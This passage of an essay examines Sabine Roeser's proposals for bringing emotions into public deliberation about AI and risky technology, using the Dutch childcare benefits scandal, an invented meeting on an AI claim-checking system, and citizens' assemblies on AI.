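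The Dutch case shows why the addition is needed. Formally, the benefits office already used its model only as a tool, since the software selected applications and people decided. But staff who couldn't see why an application had a high score lacked meaningful control over the selection. They also seldom talked to the people concerned. The office later sampled 1,200 model-selected files and found that staff had telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a childcare provider, in 140 of them. Among the childcare files, 221 applicants had not fully answered a request for information, and only 71 of them received a reminder. A caring procedure would show staff the reasons for a score, give them time to call, and let them reduce a demand that would ruin someone.

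It is less clear how far the ban on delegation extends. Danielsen and Roeser say that decisions that impinge on human lives are value-laden by definition. That would cover nearly everything a benefits office does, including routine approval of an undisputed claim. Requiring an official to deliberate over each approval would delay payments that families depend on. One reasonable compromise would be to let software approve clear cases and require a person to decide on any refusal, reduction or repayment demand.

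In a 2023 chapter on risky technologies in general, Roeser and Steinert consider who would have to change for emotions to have a place in design. They present the chapter as a research agenda because hardly anyone has studied how to do this systematically. They want engineering universities to include emotions and values in research, teaching and integrity policies. They admit that this is difficult, since policies are general and emotions respond to particular situations.

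Roeser and Steinert ask companies to let employees voice unease during design. An engineer who feels uncomfortable about a cost-saving choice may have noticed that it makes the product less safe. They also warn of "ethics-washing", or setting up an ethics programme for show, and mention that Google shut down an ethics board a week after forming it. Because voluntary efforts depend on a company's motivation, they suggest that regulators could make ethics reviews mandatory for certain firms. An AI developer's staff might be especially useful critics because they often know about problems before outsiders do, but they would need protection if they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

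Roeser and Steinert want policy makers to use procedures that examine the values behind people's emotions, and to include the public in those decisions. When values conflict, they think emotions can indicate how much each one matters to the people affected. They describe a method called satisficing, which allows a loss in one value for a gain in another as long as neither falls below a minimum level. A benefits office using this method could pursue fraud as efficiently as possible, as long as no repayment left a family without enough to live on.

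Van Wynsberghe, Ley and Roeser (2022) argue in *Ethical Aspects of Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Work Settings* that research on factory robots should consider the emotional impact on workers, not only job losses and consent. They list the effects of working with one's own replacement, the chilling effect of constant performance monitoring, and the inability to challenge computerized decisions. The Dutch parents had a similar problem with challenging decisions, because the tax office handled their objections slowly and without an independent review. A factory could have this problem even with a supervisor on every shift, if the supervisor had no authority to overrule the software's schedule.

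## How could people deliberate about AI with their emotions?

Governments have several ways of involving the public in decisions about risky technology. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and advises on a policy. In a consensus conference, a panel of citizens assesses a controversial technology. Some organisers run focus groups or ask people to work through future scenarios. Roeser and Pesch call these methods participatory risk assessment.

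Roeser and Pesch support such methods, but complain that organisers invite the public to take part and then ignore its emotions. They trace this neglect to theories of deliberative democracy, which say that citizens should reach decisions by exchanging reasons. As they read these theories, participants have to set aside their own needs, desires and emotions. This shuts out from the start anyone who hasn't learned to present their feelings as a detached argument, and Roeser and Pesch mention working-class communities as an example.

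This criticism of the theories is overstated. Many deliberative democrats contrast reason with arbitrary power, not with emotion, and give emotion a place in debate. Roeser and Pesch take their ideal of a dialogue free from power from Jürgen Habermas, a leading deliberative democrat. Their criticism of practice is more convincing. They observe that debate leaders often scold people who respond emotionally and ask them to be rational.

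Roeser and Pesch use the example of the debate in Barendrecht about storing carbon dioxide underground. Two ministers announced from a stage that the government had already decided, and added that it didn't really matter what the audience said. Roeser and Pesch argue that the residents were angry about this unfair treatment as well as the risk. But someone who cared only about good arguments would object just as strongly to a debate with a fixed outcome, so the case doesn't show that neglecting emotion was the main mistake. It does show that if officials had asked about the anger, they could have learned that residents wanted a fair division of burdens and a real say, which another safety study wouldn't have given them.

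### Eight guidelines for a debate

Roeser and Pesch offer eight guidelines for emotional deliberation:

1. Experts listen as well as inform, and people can contribute stories and imagined situations as well as arguments.
2. Nobody sits on a stage in front of an anonymous audience. A small group uses a round table. In a large hall, the panel puts questions to the audience and displays its ideas on a screen.
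3. The discussion explicitly covers values, because experts otherwise tend to steer it towards scientific evidence.
4. People talk about their emotions, and the moderator helps them say what those emotions are about.
5. The moderator asks questions instead of telling people to calm down. Examples include "What are you afraid of?" and "If you were in charge, how would you solve this problem?"
6. Participants respond to each other, not only to the experts. They can challenge one another's biases, which may be more effective than a correction from an expert. The moderator steps in if someone is disrespectful or dominates.
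7. Everyone treats the others with respect. Laypeople know things from their work and their role in society that experts may miss, and on moral questions all citizens start as equals.
8. The organisers explain what will happen with people's contributions, and when. The outcome must be genuinely open.

Much of this is ordinary good practice, and Roeser and Pesch acknowledge that existing methods already include several of the guidelines. Their main addition is to treat an emotion as a reason to ask a question. They describe the approach as a sketch, which organisers can use on its own or build into something like a citizens' jury.

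Ten years later, *Emotional Deliberation approach infographic* (Roeser, 2026) turned the sketch into a tool for policy makers and for people who organise or chair public events about technology. Its three parts cover the content of the deliberation, the process and example questions.

### An invented case: checking benefit claims

Suppose a city is considering an AI system that would choose which benefit claims to check. The Dutch childcare scandal makes this case realistic, but the meeting described here is invented and doesn't come from Roeser.

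The city invites 24 people: twelve residents chosen at random, six people who receive benefits, two caseworkers, a fraud investigator, a lawyer, the engineer who would install the system and the councillor responsible for it. They sit at round tables, with the officials spread among the residents. Beforehand, the council promises to keep open the option of rejecting the system and to answer every recommendation in writing.

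After the engineer explains how the system works, a mother of two says it frightens her. He replies that it makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers do. The moderator asks her what she is afraid of. She says she doesn't mind being checked, but the last time the city examined her claim, it stopped her payments for two months before finding nothing wrong, and she had to borrow money for the rent. Her fear is about security, and a more accurate system would make another such check less likely but no less damaging. She says she would be much less worried if the payments continued during a check.

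A retired bus driver is angry about people who cheat. The moderator asks him why, and he says cheating is unfair to everyone who follows the rules. He also admits that he was thinking of an immigrant neighbour he knows nothing about, and that this embarrasses him. Roeser and Pesch draw on the philosopher Michael Lacewing for the idea that people can examine an emotion through their feelings about it. The driver's embarrassment helps him separate his concern for fairness from his suspicion of the neighbour.

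Another resident is afraid that the system will read her private messages. The engineer shows her the list of data it uses, and she stops worrying. One of the caseworkers then says she feels uneasy because she starts looking for something wrong in a file once a computer has flagged it. She is worried about her own impartiality.

The group can now ask for figures that nobody had thought to calculate. Suppose the city checks 1,000 claims a year, each check takes two months and the average benefit is €1,000 a month. If 300 of the claims are invalid, continuing to pay during the checks would cost up to €600,000, some of which the city might never recover. Stopping all the payments would temporarily withhold €1.4 million from 700 households entitled to it. The mother's fear doesn't determine how the group should weigh these amounts, but it is a reason to consider the second one.

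The group recommends a one-year trial in which payments continue during a check. It also wants the city to mix randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones, without telling caseworkers which are which. That would protect claimants from caseworkers' bias and show whether the system finds more errors than random selection does.

A good welfare lawyer might have proposed all this without anyone feeling afraid. The procedure is most useful when no such lawyer is present, or when the lawyer has never had to live without the payments.

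Roeser has suggested other ways of making such choices concrete. In a slide presentation, Roeser (2019) proposed that experts and laypeople develop scenarios for morally acceptable technologies together. Roeser and Steinert describe an interactive dashboard that would let the public try different mixes of energy sources and see the effects on different people. The city could build a similar dashboard that lets participants change the number of claims the system selects and see which households would face a check.

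### What art could add

Most people never see a benefits system select a file, so Hayenhjelm's doubt about whether emotions can guide people in such abstract cases is also a problem for emotional deliberation. Roeser's most distinctive answer is art. Danielsen and Roeser draw on Nussbaum's idea that a work of art can move the imagination from the general to the particular. They add that people use imagination to picture a possibility and emotions to evaluate it. Artists can also exaggerate a technology or explore one that doesn't exist yet. In her 2024 slides, Roeser describes literature and film as places to train and expand moral emotions.

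Danielsen and Roeser's example is *The Invention and Conclusion of the Eye* (2017), an audio play by the Norwegian artist Toril Johannessen. In it, a scientist called Mx writes an encyclopedia article about the evolution of the eye with the help of a language-learning program called Triple Star. The program updates its information to match whatever Mx asserts. When she tries to discuss something with it, it only repeats what she said earlier.

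Mx looks forward to "clear sight", when technology will let the brain form images without the eyes. People will see what must be there according to calculations, and everyone will see the same thing. Mx is delighted because she thinks personal viewpoints get in the way of knowledge. Danielsen and Roeser suggest that listeners may feel curious, uneasy, or afraid of losing something central to being human. They think such feelings can make people aware of what their own way of seeing means to them. In their interpretation, the play takes the ideal of scientific objectivity to an extreme and shows how little room that ideal leaves for human needs and values.

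This interpretation is plausible, but it is their own, and they note that Johannessen has not said which technologies the play is about. They also collected no data, so they have no evidence of how audiences respond. A listener who finds human disagreement exhausting might share Mx's enthusiasm. Even a listener who reacted as they expect would learn more about the value of a personal viewpoint than about whether a particular city should buy a particular system. A play about a family whose benefits have stopped would be more relevant to that decision, but it would push the audience harder towards one answer.

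On 13 June 2025, Roeser took part in a panel on making responsible AI tools with artists, at the PublicSpaces conference in Amsterdam. *Creating Responsible AI Tools with Artists at PublicSpaces 2025*, an account by the organiser, Waag, summarises her contribution in terms close to the paper's, with art promoting imagination and empathy. The game designer James Patton argued instead that creative workers had won royalties by unionising after the invention of recording, and that they need similar collective protection from AI. His point complicates Roeser's proposal, because artists who help the public think about AI may have a financial interest in the outcome. Such an interest is not a reason to exclude artists or engineers, but the other participants should know about it.

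### Does feeling heard help people accept a decision?

Roeser and Pesch expect emotional deliberation to be fairer and to lead to morally better decisions. They also expect people to be more willing to accept the outcome, because they will feel respected and heard. This willingness is the easiest of the three effects to test.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment that comes close. They recruited 181 people online and gave them proposals about the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. Some participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Some used an interactive display of other people's positions, where they could hear those people describe their experiences in recordings. Others did both or neither. Every participant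 then faced decisions that went against their stated preferences.

People who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, reported more trust and understanding, and saw other people as more rational and more worthy of respect. They did not consistently become more curious about other people or more willing to engage with them, because hearing opposing views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

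This supports Roeser and Pesch's prediction to some extent. But the display combined personal stories with a map of opinions and questions that encouraged reflection, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of emotion. The participants also had little to lose from the decisions. Fulay and colleagues measured only whether people thought a decision was legitimate. A government could fall into a milder version of the populist pitfall by using moving stories to make people accept an unjust policy.

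A similar problem arises with an online citizens' assembly that the Finnish region of Satakunta held about its plan for the years up to 2050. Half the participants also imagined travelling into the future. *Hopes over fears*, an analysis of the assembly, reports that deliberation promoted hopefulness and compassion and reduced negative emotions. Roeser would hope for compassion, but less fear is an improvement only if the fear was unfounded or the plan has dealt with its cause.

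### Loud voices and missing ones

If emotions count as contributions, the person who shows the most emotion may get the most attention. Roeser and Pesch rely on the moderator to prevent this. In *Hard to Say, Hard to Hear, Heart to Heart*, Stains and Sarrouf (2022) draw on their experience of leading dialogues. They write that strong emotion can be valuable but can be dangerous when expressed without limits, and they argue that good planning and facilitation can help participants regulate their emotions.

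The target of an emotion also seems to matter. In 903 comments from a 2015 online consultation about the future of coal mining in western Germany, feelings about the issue were associated with more respectful and better-argued exchanges, while feelings about other participants were associated with worse ones, although that second link was statistically weak. Comment length made more difference than either kind of emotion.

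If a moderator lets people be angry about the proposal but not at each other, that rule needs an exception for officials, who take part alongside residents in emotional deliberation. If a councillor has misled people before, their distrust of him is relevant to the decision. They should be able to criticise what he did in office without insulting him.

The opposite danger is that some people will stay silent. A request to share feelings can disadvantage people who are reserved or have learned to hide their distress from officials, just as rules that favour detached argument disadvantage people who haven't learned to argue that way. The mother in the invented case had to describe her debts in front of her neighbours. Organisers could let people write something down first or, as Fulay and colleagues did, let them record their experiences in private.

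Some people never take part in such meetings. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who replied to a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend. University graduates made up 49% of these volunteers, compared with 44% of everyone who replied. A weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5% of the final 40 participants. But very few of the 40 were unemployed, and most had at least enough money. A city that used a draw like this to discuss its benefits system might hear from almost nobody who depended on benefits, which is why the invented meeting reserved six seats.

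The assembly's participants set their own rules, including balanced speaking time, and did an exercise called the "power walk" to become aware of inequalities among themselves. The 39 who completed the final questionnaire rated respect at 10.1 out of 11 on average, so most seem to have been satisfied. The participants turned their expectations and concerns into proposals, although the assembly was not a test of Roeser's method. Because they worried about dependence on AI, they recommended more money for sport, theatre and other activities that bring people together.

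### Who shapes the emotions?

Organisers influence a deliberation by choosing its experts, questions and artworks. The Swiss case shows how hard it is to judge whether they have chosen fairly. The EPFL AI Center ran the assembly with the University of Geneva, and one of the centre's professors introduced the participants to AI. By the end, participants viewed AI more favourably on average, and they recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the possible recipients.

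None of this proves manipulation. Participants may simply have learned something, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also made demands that AI companies might dislike, including a tax on providers that cause lasting job losses. But people who have been skilfully manipulated may not notice, so their ratings can't rule it out. An organiser with an interest in AI could let critics choose half the speakers and half the artworks.

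Online debate gives platform designers similar power. In a 2020 chapter, Lavinia Marin and Roeser argue that social media convey emotions incompletely because they depend heavily on text, which encourages cruder emotional expression. In their 2023 chapter, Roeser and Steinert add that platforms reward emotional content and tend to favour unreflective emotions over ones such as compassion. They consider whether emotional deliberation works only in person, but see nothing in social media that rules it out online. One idea they take from Marin and Roeser is a prompt that appears while someone is typing a potentially hurtful message, giving the writer a chance to reconsider.

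Such a prompt might prevent some cruelty, but it would also let a company decide which emotions deserve a warning. A justified accusation can hurt too. The platform's users should be able to see and challenge the rules behind the prompt.

### From discussion to decision

Roeser and Pesch want participants to know what will happen with their contributions, but they don't say who should make the final decision. In practice, someone other than the participants usually makes it. The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, which its organisers describe as a basis for further political reflection. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a citizens' jury of 24 people in Ireland discussed AI in healthcare from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. The jury believed that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans".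 The Swiss participants also opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. Both groups came close to Danielsen and Roeser's conclusion that AI should support such decisions, but neither could require anyone to act on it.

There are good reasons not to make such a group's recommendations binding. Voters didn't choose its members and can't remove them, and a different draw might have produced different advice. But if officials can quietly ignore the recommendations, participants may feel much as the residents of Barendrecht did.

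The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the British government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. A permanent body could follow up on its earlier advice, which a group that meets for four days can't easily do. A city could do something similar by inviting its participants back after a year. If they had asked the council to continue payments during checks and it had refused, it would then have to explain its reasons to them and show them how many families had lost money they were entitled to.
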